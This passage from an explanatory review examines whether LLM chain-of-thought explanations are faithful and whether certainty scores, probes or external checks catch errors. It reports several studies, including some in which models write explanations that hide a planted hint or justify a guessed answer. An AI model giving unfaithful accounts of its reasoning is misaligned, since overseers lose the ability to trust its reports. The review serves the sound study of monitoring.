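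The evidence for both kinds of explanation consists of InstructGPT's averages on the five benchmarks. For chains of thought, the paper reports that the trend held for four of the five. Chance could easily produce this, because even if certainty and faithfulness were unrelated, at least four of the five benchmarks would fall in the same order on both measures 14% of the time (in 17 of the 120 possible orderings).

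The answer format could also produce the trend. On the two benchmarks whose questions have only two possible answers, many early answers match the final one by chance, which lowers the faithfulness score. If explanations also agree less on those benchmarks than on arithmetic, certainty and faithfulness will rise together across benchmarks for reasons unrelated to any single explanation.

Even a strong trend across averages can't vouch for a particular explanation. Here are two invented benchmarks with ten explanations each.

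| Benchmark | Faithful explanations | Unfaithful explanations | Average certainty | Share faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, each with certainty 0.70 | 4, each with certainty 0.95 | 0.80 | 60% |
| B | 4, each with certainty 0.35 | 6, each with certainty 0.60 | 0.50 | 40% |

Tanneru and colleagues suggest that an explanation's certainty can be used to test its faithfulness. This goes beyond their evidence, because they measured the faithfulness of chains of thought only for each benchmark as a whole. The benchmark with more certain explanations also has more faithful ones, but within each benchmark, every unfaithful explanation is more certain than every faithful one.

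### Do these tests measure faithfulness?

Early answering gives a model a lower faithfulness score if it can answer without its written steps. A strong model can add 17 and 11 straight from the question, so it will answer 28 wherever the researcher cuts the explanation, even if the steps describe its method accurately. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) examined a related measure of how much a model's answers depend on its chain of thought. After they corrected for models' preferences for particular answer options, the measure correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74), so they doubt that it measures faithfulness.

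Human judgments allow a more direct check. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) contains more than 1,000 explanations from four models, each labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues compared the labels with several automatic scores. One score measures how much removing each step in turn changes the probability of the final answer. Another, similar to early answering, measures how much the answer probabilities shift as the model is shown more of the explanation. Both should be higher for faithful explanations, but on 633 explanations from two open models their AUROCs were 0.35 and 0.37. Explanations that people judged faithful usually scored lower, probably because a model that has really solved a problem can recover from a missing step. If early answering has the same fault, the trend in the original study could even be misleading about the direction of the effect.

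The labels also suggest how a link with correctness can pass for a link with faithfulness.

| Answer | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Wrong | 281 | 233 | 45% |

Suppose a certainty score ranks correct answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80 but contains no other information about faithfulness. With these counts, it would still rank faithful explanations above unfaithful ones with an AUROC of 0.62. A fair test therefore has to examine correct and wrong answers separately. The annotators probably also knew which answers were wrong, which may have made them more suspicious of those explanations.

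Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, came closer to testing the link one response at a time. They used a language model to identify which earlier steps each step logically needs, then measured how much the tested model's token probabilities depended on other earlier steps. They considered the reasoning less faithful when these other steps accounted for a larger share of the dependence. As a check, they told a model that an expert endorsed its original answer and that it must not mention the endorsement. On the MATH benchmark, these instructions raised the unfaithful share at the answer from 3.1% to 5.0%.

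In every model and benchmark tested, answers with less concentrated token probabilities were less faithful by this measure, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. Part of this correlation may result from how the measure works, because if a model assigns its answer a probability near 1 with or without the extra steps, the measure records almost no extra dependence. The certainty of the answer had no clear relation to the faithfulness of the whole explanation (correlations of 0.04 to 0.15 for the largest model). The relation between a step's own certainty and its faithfulness weakened, and sometimes reversed, for steps further from the answer.

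Neither the faithfulness of the answer nor that of the whole explanation was consistently related to correctness. The human labels are consistently related to it, so the two approaches probably capture different things.

### When does the answer stop changing?

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used a finer version of early answering to find the point at which a reasoning model settles on its answer. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, forced the model to answer, and recorded the answer and its probability. The commitment boundary is their term for the sentence that raises this probability the most. They tested three open models on mathematics, logic and science questions, and kept only cases where the model failed without reasoning.

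The change was usually abrupt. For GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest and came 43–68% of the way through the chain of thought, depending on the benchmark. For a Gemma 4 model, it often came only 13–23% of the way through. Reasoning after that point had little effect on the forced answer.

To test this further, they changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on AIME problems by up to 5.

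| Numbers changed | Answer kept, changes before the boundary | Answer kept, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the model still had the intact first part when the changes came after the boundary, but had only the damaged text when they came before it. The later text can still matter, since the answer changed in 28% of runs when half of the later numbers were wrong.

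Words of doubt did not mark the point where the answer settled. Similar shares of sentences before and after it opened with words such as "wait", "but" or "check". The SELFDOUBT study found that hedges can still help predict errors, which could happen if models write more of them on hard questions. But a "wait" may come long after the answer has settled. High confidence doesn't show that the answer has settled either. On MATH problems, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes gave an intermediate answer a high probability (0.69 on average) and later dropped it.

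Scalena and colleagues caution that the text after the boundary may have uses other than changing the answer. It might affect stated confidence. When Yoon and colleagues removed the hedges from a model's reasoning, its stated confidence changed but its accuracy stayed the same.

Early answering can also underrate a faithful explanation. If a model finds its answer a fifth of the way through its explanation and spends the rest checking it, about four cuts in five will give the final answer. Early answering would rate this explanation as largely unfaithful, even if the first fifth describes exactly how the model found the answer and the rest is a real check.

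### Correct answers without the supporting facts

A model can also choose correctly without knowing the facts that a good explanation would cite. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. One describes a physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and was a foreign member of the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model must choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether each man had won the prize. These are the results for DeepSeek V3.2 Chat:

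| Separate facts answered correctly | Correct choices | Wrong choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,141 | 600 | 65.5% |
| One | 665 | 468 | 58.7% |
| Neither | 30 | 21 | 58.8% |

Only 62.15% of the correct choices were accompanied by correct facts about both scientists. A model that gets just one fact right has given the same answer about both, for example that both won the prize, so its answers don't support choosing one over the other. DeepSeek still chose correctly in 58.7% of these cases, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so many of these correct choices were probably lucky.

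DeepSeek V3.2 Chat had the lowest figure of the eight model settings tested. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort gave both facts with 91% of its correct choices, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had helped to write the questions, gave both with 98%.

Hu and colleagues asked only for a name, so they did not test explanations. But if DeepSeek had guessed Witten and then explained that Einstein won the prize and Witten did not, the explanation would have been true and convincing but unfaithful. DeepSeek's stated confidence would not have helped identify wrong guesses, since it averaged 84.89 for correct choices and 84.93 for wrong ones. In the other seven settings, confidence was 6 to 21 points higher for correct choices.

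### How to test single explanations

Even a strong link between certainty and correctness would not show whether certain explanations are faithful. Explanations may agree because the model follows the same sound method each time and describes it accurately, or because it strongly favours one answer from the start and writes similar justifications for it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) identifies this initial belief as a confounder, because it affects both the chain of thought and how an explanation's features relate to its faithfulness.

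Researchers could separate these possibilities by planting a hint and measuring its influence. They would run each question many times with the hint and many times without it, to see how much the hint raises the chance of the hinted answer. For questions where the effect is large, they would take the runs that gave the hinted answer and divide the explanations into those that mention the hint and those that don't. They could then calculate, within each question, how often an explanation that mentions the hint has a higher certainty score than one that doesn't. The explanations compared would all be for the same question and the same answer, so neither difficulty nor correctness could produce a difference.

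The researchers would have to remove any sentence about the hint before scoring how well the explanations agree. Otherwise, if most explanations leave out the hint, the few that mention it would score lower just for mentioning it. The researchers would also need to keep the measures of certainty and faithfulness separate. This is hard because, as *Position* (2026) points out in arguing for training models to be self-consistent, tests like early answering can also count as tests of self-consistency.

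Hints are only one kind of hidden influence. An easier first step would be to calculate certainty scores for the labelled explanations in *FaithCoT-Bench* and analyse correct and wrong answers separately. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures single explanations another way, by whether they help a second model predict the first model's behaviour. An explanation scores +1 if it corrects the second model's prediction, −1 if it makes a correct prediction wrong and 0 if it changes nothing. Explanations that followed longer reasoning scored slightly worse, but the paper warns that hard questions may both lengthen the reasoning and make the model's behaviour harder to predict. A study of certainty using this score would face the same problem unless it compared explanations of the same question.

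## Can explanation certainty catch errors in a deployed model?

A certainty score can be useful even if nobody knows how the model reached its answers. A company that runs a chatbot could have people check the answers with the lowest scores and release the rest. How well this works depends equally on the score's AUROC and on how often the model is wrong.

### One detector, two error rates

Wang and Zhang tested the original study's agreement formula on newer models and measured an average AUROC of 0.70. If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, this means their averages are 0.74 standard deviations apart.

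Suppose the company sets its threshold so that 10% of correct answers score below it. The threshold is then 1.28 standard deviations below the average for correct answers, but only 0.54 below the average for wrong ones. About 29% of wrong answers score lower than that, so the detector catches 29% of the errors. This is how it would perform on 10,000 answers:

| | Model wrong 20% of the time | Model wrong 2% of the time |
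|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 589 of 2,000 | 59 of 200 |
| False alarms | 800 | 980 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 42% | 6% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 16% | 1.6% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, because AUROC compares one correct answer with one wrong answer and so doesn't depend on how many there are of each. But a reviewer works through a mixture of the two, so the error rate matters. A flag multiplies the odds of an error by 0.295/0.10, or about 3, at either rate. When 20% of answers are wrong, a flag raises the odds from 1:4 to about 3:4, and the reviewer finds one error in every 2.4 flagged answers. When 2% are wrong, it raises the odds from 1:49 to only about 3:49, and the reviewer finds one error in every 18.

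Checking the flagged answers may be worthwhile even when only one in 18 is wrong. If the reviewer always recognises an error, checking is justified on average when the harm from a released error outweighs the effort of 18 checks, which is likely for drug doses but unlikely for film recommendations.

The company could raise the threshold to catch more errors, but catching 80% of them with this score would also flag 54% of correct answers. Catching 80% of errors while flagging only 10% of correct answers would require a score with an AUROC of about 0.93. The problem gets harder as models improve, because errors become rarer and the model may repeat a larger share of the remaining ones with certainty.

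### Withholding answers

Instead of paying for checks, a company can withhold the flagged answers. Researchers judge this kind of selective answering by its coverage, which is the share of questions that the system answers, and its selective risk, which is the share of those answers that are wrong. The same detector gives these results at different thresholds:

| Coverage | Selective risk, 20% wrong overall | Selective risk, 2% wrong overall |
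|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 2% |
| 80% | 15% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 7% | 0.6% |

Withholding half of the answers roughly halves the error rate. A company whose model has a 20% error rate would have to withhold more than nine in ten answers to bring it down to 5% or less.

Selective risk and coverage can each be misleading without the other. Sadi and colleagues point out that a model can achieve a low selective risk by declining every hard question. In their own results, removing the subject from the questions raised the selective risk, which makes the models look more dangerous. But coverage fell from 98.3% to 66.3%, so the share of all questions answered wrongly fell slightly, from 38.5% to 34.5%. The main change was a drop in correct answers, from 59.9% to 31.8% of all questions.

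Their models' spontaneous hedges would not have helped much to decide which answers to withhold. Withholding every hedged answer would have removed 17% of the attempted answers and lowered the error rate by only about four percentage points.

### Access to the scores

Many scores in the research literature need information that companies don't give customers, such as the token probabilities that OpenAI withholds for GPT-6 Astra. Access also depends on the settings. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes trying to use token probabilities as a confidence score for classifying texts. Both models returned the probabilities with reasoning switched off, but stopped when the user also required a fixed reply format, which automated systems often need so that other software can read the reply.

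Using an open model doesn't guarantee access to token probabilities. Sadi and colleagues used five open models through a cloud service that returned empty token-probability fields on every call. To be sure of getting the probabilities, a company has to run the model itself or find a service that returns them.

Chains of thought are similarly hard to get. OpenAI gives developers a summary of the reasoning from the models it hosts, but not the original text, according to its guide *Reasoning models*. Developers can read the full text from its open gpt-oss models (OpenAI, *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*). Counting hedges in a summary partly measures the style of whatever wrote the summary. Even full access may become less useful. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems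 without visible reasoning.

These restrictions apply to customers. A company such as OpenAI can compute any of the scores on its own models and could show users the result without revealing the reasoning.

### The cost of asking again

Agreement scores don't need special access, but every repetition costs money. According to OpenAI's guide, the hidden reasoning for one answer takes from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which OpenAI charges for as output.

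According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol launched at $10 per million output tokens. At that price, a 5,000-token answer costs 5 cents, and 10,000 such answers cost $500. Running each question ten more times adds $5,000. The detector above would therefore cost about $8.50 per error caught if the model is wrong 20% of the time and $85 if it is wrong 2% of the time, excluding reviewers' pay.

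Two ways of saving money have drawbacks. GPT-6 Luna costs a twentieth as much as Sol, so the ten extra runs would cost only $250, but they would measure Luna's consistency rather than Sol's. OpenAI also gives a 40% discount on some models if the developer accepts a wait of up to eight hours for the results. That could suit a company that checks its answers overnight, but not a live chatbot.

A company could also check every answer's stated confidence or hedge count, which costs almost nothing extra, and repeat only the questions whose answers seem uncertain. This would save money but miss any wrong answer that scored as certain.

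### Thresholds that stop working

A company has to choose its threshold using past answers, and the scores can shift afterwards. Suppose a new version of the model scores every answer, right or wrong, half a standard deviation higher. The AUROC is still 0.70, but the old threshold now flags 4% of correct answers and catches 15% of the errors instead of 29%. The company would notice fewer flags, which could also mean that the model had improved.

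Models change often enough for this to matter. OpenAI offers developers the model name "chat-latest", which always refers to the newest model in ChatGPT and switched to a new one on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Developers who choose a specific model are only partly protected from changes. In September, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, and advised developers who use images to rerun their tests.

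A score can also stop working when the model stays the same but the task changes. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and a model has to find it among 24 similar ones. They asked GPT-4.1 how likely each piece was to be the one the person meant. Over 554 moves, the probability it gave to the piece it had placed had an AUROC of 0.65. On the 228 moves from the first two puzzles of some games, the AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance. A company that had tested the score only on the full set would have wrongly expected it to help on those 228 moves.

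The score also responded much more to errors caused by vague descriptions than to errors caused by similar-looking pieces. When the researchers made the descriptions vaguer, the model's errors and its uncertainty rose together. When they added pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% while uncertainty barely changed, because the model often chose a look-alike with almost the same certainty as it had chosen the right piece. Testing only vague descriptions would have made the score seem much more reliable than it was.

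### Long tasks

Tasks for AI agents, such as finding and fixing a bug, often take many steps. If the detector checks each of 50 steps and raises a false alarm on 10% of correct ones, a run without any mistakes has a 99.5% chance of at least one alarm, assuming the alarms are independent. In practice, they may cluster. To limit false alarms to one faultless run in ten, the company would have to lower the false alarm rate to about 0.2% per step. At that rate, a score with an AUROC of 0.70 would catch fewer than 2% of the wrong steps.

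Mistakes also carry over from step to step. If an agent misreads a file early on, its later steps may follow correctly from the misreading, and it may be certain of each one with good reason. A detector based on uncertainty therefore has to catch the misreading itself, because the later steps may show no doubt.

Repeating a long task is harder than repeating a question. A company that ran its supply-ordering agent ten times could end up with ten orders, unless it had a simulated copy of the systems involved. It could instead ask the agent several times what it would do next and carry out only one of the proposals. Agreement between the proposals would measure certainty about the next step, but not about the plan behind it.

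An agent can also show doubt by asking a question before it acts. In the puzzle game, GPT-4.1 did this on only 3.5% of instructions, although about half of its placements were wrong. GPT-5.5 asked on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5 asked more often on moves that GPT-4.1 had got wrong in the original games (22%) than on moves GPT-4.1 had got right (11%). With written descriptions of the pieces instead of pictures, the rates were 29% and 27%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

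### What a guarantee covers

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee. Li and Huai (2025) offer one in a paper whose title, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering*, is almost the same as the original study's. It applies to explanations that list the important words in a question. The method works as follows:

1. The model rates the importance of every word in the question from 0 to 1.
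2. The explanation includes every word with a rating of at least 1 − λ, so a larger λ gives a longer list.
3. The researchers take n questions on which people have marked the essential words. They calculate the average share of marked words missing from the lists, and choose the smallest λ that keeps this share at or below α − (1 − α)/n.

Here α is the share of missing words that the user is willing to accept. If E* is the set of marked words in a new question and C is the model's list, the guarantee is

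$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-\frac{|E^*\cap C|}{|E^*|}\right]\le\alpha$$

On average, the lists will miss at most a share α of the words that people consider essential. With α = 0.45, Gemini 2.0 Flash's lists missed 44% of those words on a set of clinical cases.

The guarantee holds even if the model's ratings are poor, because poor ratings only make λ larger and the lists longer. But it holds on average, so the list for any one question may miss every marked word. It also requires the new questions to be exchangeable with the ones used to choose λ, which roughly means they come from the same source. Li and Huai have a second version that still holds if someone replaces a limited number of words with synonyms.

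Neither version guarantees that the answer is correct. In the peach problem, people might mark "11", "fewer" and "17", and a model could list all three and still get the answer wrong by subtracting. Neither version guarantees faithfulness either, because people mark the words they find essential, which may not be the words that influenced the model.

The same mathematics could limit errors. A company would count a loss of 1 for each wrong answer it released and 0 otherwise, then choose a score threshold using answers people had already graded. With α = 0.05, no more than 5% of all questions would receive a wrong answer on average. An uninformative score would also meet this limit, but only by withholding most of the answers. Updating the model could break the guarantee, because the new answers would no longer be exchangeable with the old ones.

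### Reading the model's internal state

A probe uses the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, rather than its text to estimate whether an answer is correct. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested probes on eleven open models with up to 14 billion parameters, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They gave each model correct and wrong answers to each question and recorded its internal state at the last token.

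A very simple probe worked about as well as a trained classifier. It averages the states for correct answers and for wrong answers, giving two points, μ_c and μ_i. It then scores a new state x by its distance from each:

$$\mathrm{conf}(x)=\frac{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert}}{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert}+e^{-\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert}}$$

If x is 3 away from the average for correct answers and 4 away from the average for wrong ones, the score is 0.73.

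The trained classifier had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. Question difficulty can't explain this, because the researchers paired correct and wrong answers to the same questions. Probes did much better here than two output-based scores (how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, and the probability of "true" when the model judges its own answer). This suggests probes could catch some of the errors that a model repeats with certainty. On ordinary questions, though, probes were no better than the output-based scores.

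Probes are also sensitive to a change of task. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on one set of questions and tested it on another, its AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, so some probes tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones. Training on several sets together gave 0.73 to 0.91. A company would therefore want marked answers from its own tasks, though perhaps not many. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 25 marked answers were enough for an AUROC of 0.69, about 90% of the AUROC with the full data.

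The researchers supplied the answers, so their results may not carry over to mistakes in text the model writes freely. They leave testing this to future work. A probe reads the model's internal state, which only someone running the model can access, so customers of OpenAI's hosted models can't use one.

### Checking against something outside the model

An external check can expose a wrong answer even if the model repeats it in every run without hedging. If a question says Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, a model might compute 17 − 11 = 6 and answer that Steven has 6. But then Jake would have −5 peaches, not the 17 given in the question. Checking only the arithmetic with a calculator would miss the error, so the check has to compare the answer with the question.

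Many tasks allow similar checks. A programmer can run a program's tests, and a reader can compare a factual claim with its source. These checks cover only what someone has thought to test or can look up, so a program can pass its tests and still contain errors. A certainty score needs neither a test nor a source, so it can help people decide what else to check.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether sources help ordinary readers. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no or two-option questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. The table gives the share of cases in which people submitted the chatbot's answer as their own:

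| What came with the answer | Chatbot correct | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People followed wrong answers more often than correct ones in the first two rows because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to follow the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to follow correct answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every chatbot's links.

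Even when the chatbot gave sources and no explanation, people followed 68% of its wrong answers, and 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a link and 24% of the time if they didn't. Part of that difference may reflect the kind of person who opens links.

### How readers judge explanations

Researchers can use AUROC to measure how well readers of explanations detect errors, just as they do for a score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Their AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' token probabilities for the same answers had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The token probabilities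 therefore contained information about correctness that the explanations didn't convey.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations and how certain their wording was. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Readers trusted answers less when the wording expressed uncertainty.

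The researchers also simulated a system that matches these phrases to the model's token probability, keeping only the cases in which a reader had happened to see the matching phrase. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and more accurate at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. Most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer. When they replaced the model's answer, their new answer was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answers they rejected. A warning is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert.

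Readers can sometimes find an error from the explanation alone. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues wrote for wrong answers with ChatGPT's help contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People followed the wrong answer in 70% of cases when its explanation was inconsistent and in 83% when it was consistent.

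The researchers didn't create the inconsistencies deliberately, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. None of the explanations for correct answers contradicted itself, so the study doesn't show whether inconsistencies would also have made people reject correct answers. The study also covers contradictions within one explanation, not disagreement between separate runs, which users normally don't see.

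### Do hedges help people catch errors?

Poelitz and colleagues tested this with 210 people who read recordings of the puzzle game. The readers knew which piece the model should have placed and had to decide whether to accept its move. The researchers changed the model's message, or let readers see the board, but kept the moves the same.

| What readers saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
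|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, readers couldn't tell correct moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped even though it expressed no doubt, because readers could compare the piece with what they had asked for. Showing the board, also an external check, helped them catch even more errors, but they rejected more correct moves too.

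Adding hedges to wrong moves helped further, reducing acceptance of those moves from 59% with the description alone to 34% (p = 0.014). But the researchers used the true answers to decide which moves to hedge. No deployed system could do this, because it would have to know which moves were wrong.

The more realistic version hedged whenever the model's uncertainty passed a threshold, roughly equivalent to an even choice among four pieces. Compared with the description alone, acceptance changed as follows:

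| Move | Description alone | Hedges from the model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| Correct, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Correct, not hedged | 69% | 72% |

The rise from 56% to 62% doesn't establish that people trust an answer more when a model that sometimes hedges does not hedge, though that is plausible. Poelitz and colleagues report no separate p-value for the rise and call none of the differences in acceptance between these two conditions significant, including the fall from 57% to 41% for the errors with hedges (p = 0.22). When the researchers placed the hedges using the true answers, acceptance of the errors without hedges fell instead, from 51% to 37%.

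The experiment also tested an unusually poor signal. The model's stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.50 on these moves, which is no better than chance, and 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. Readers who took the hedges seriously therefore had little to gain, and the largest change was that they accepted fewer correct moves.
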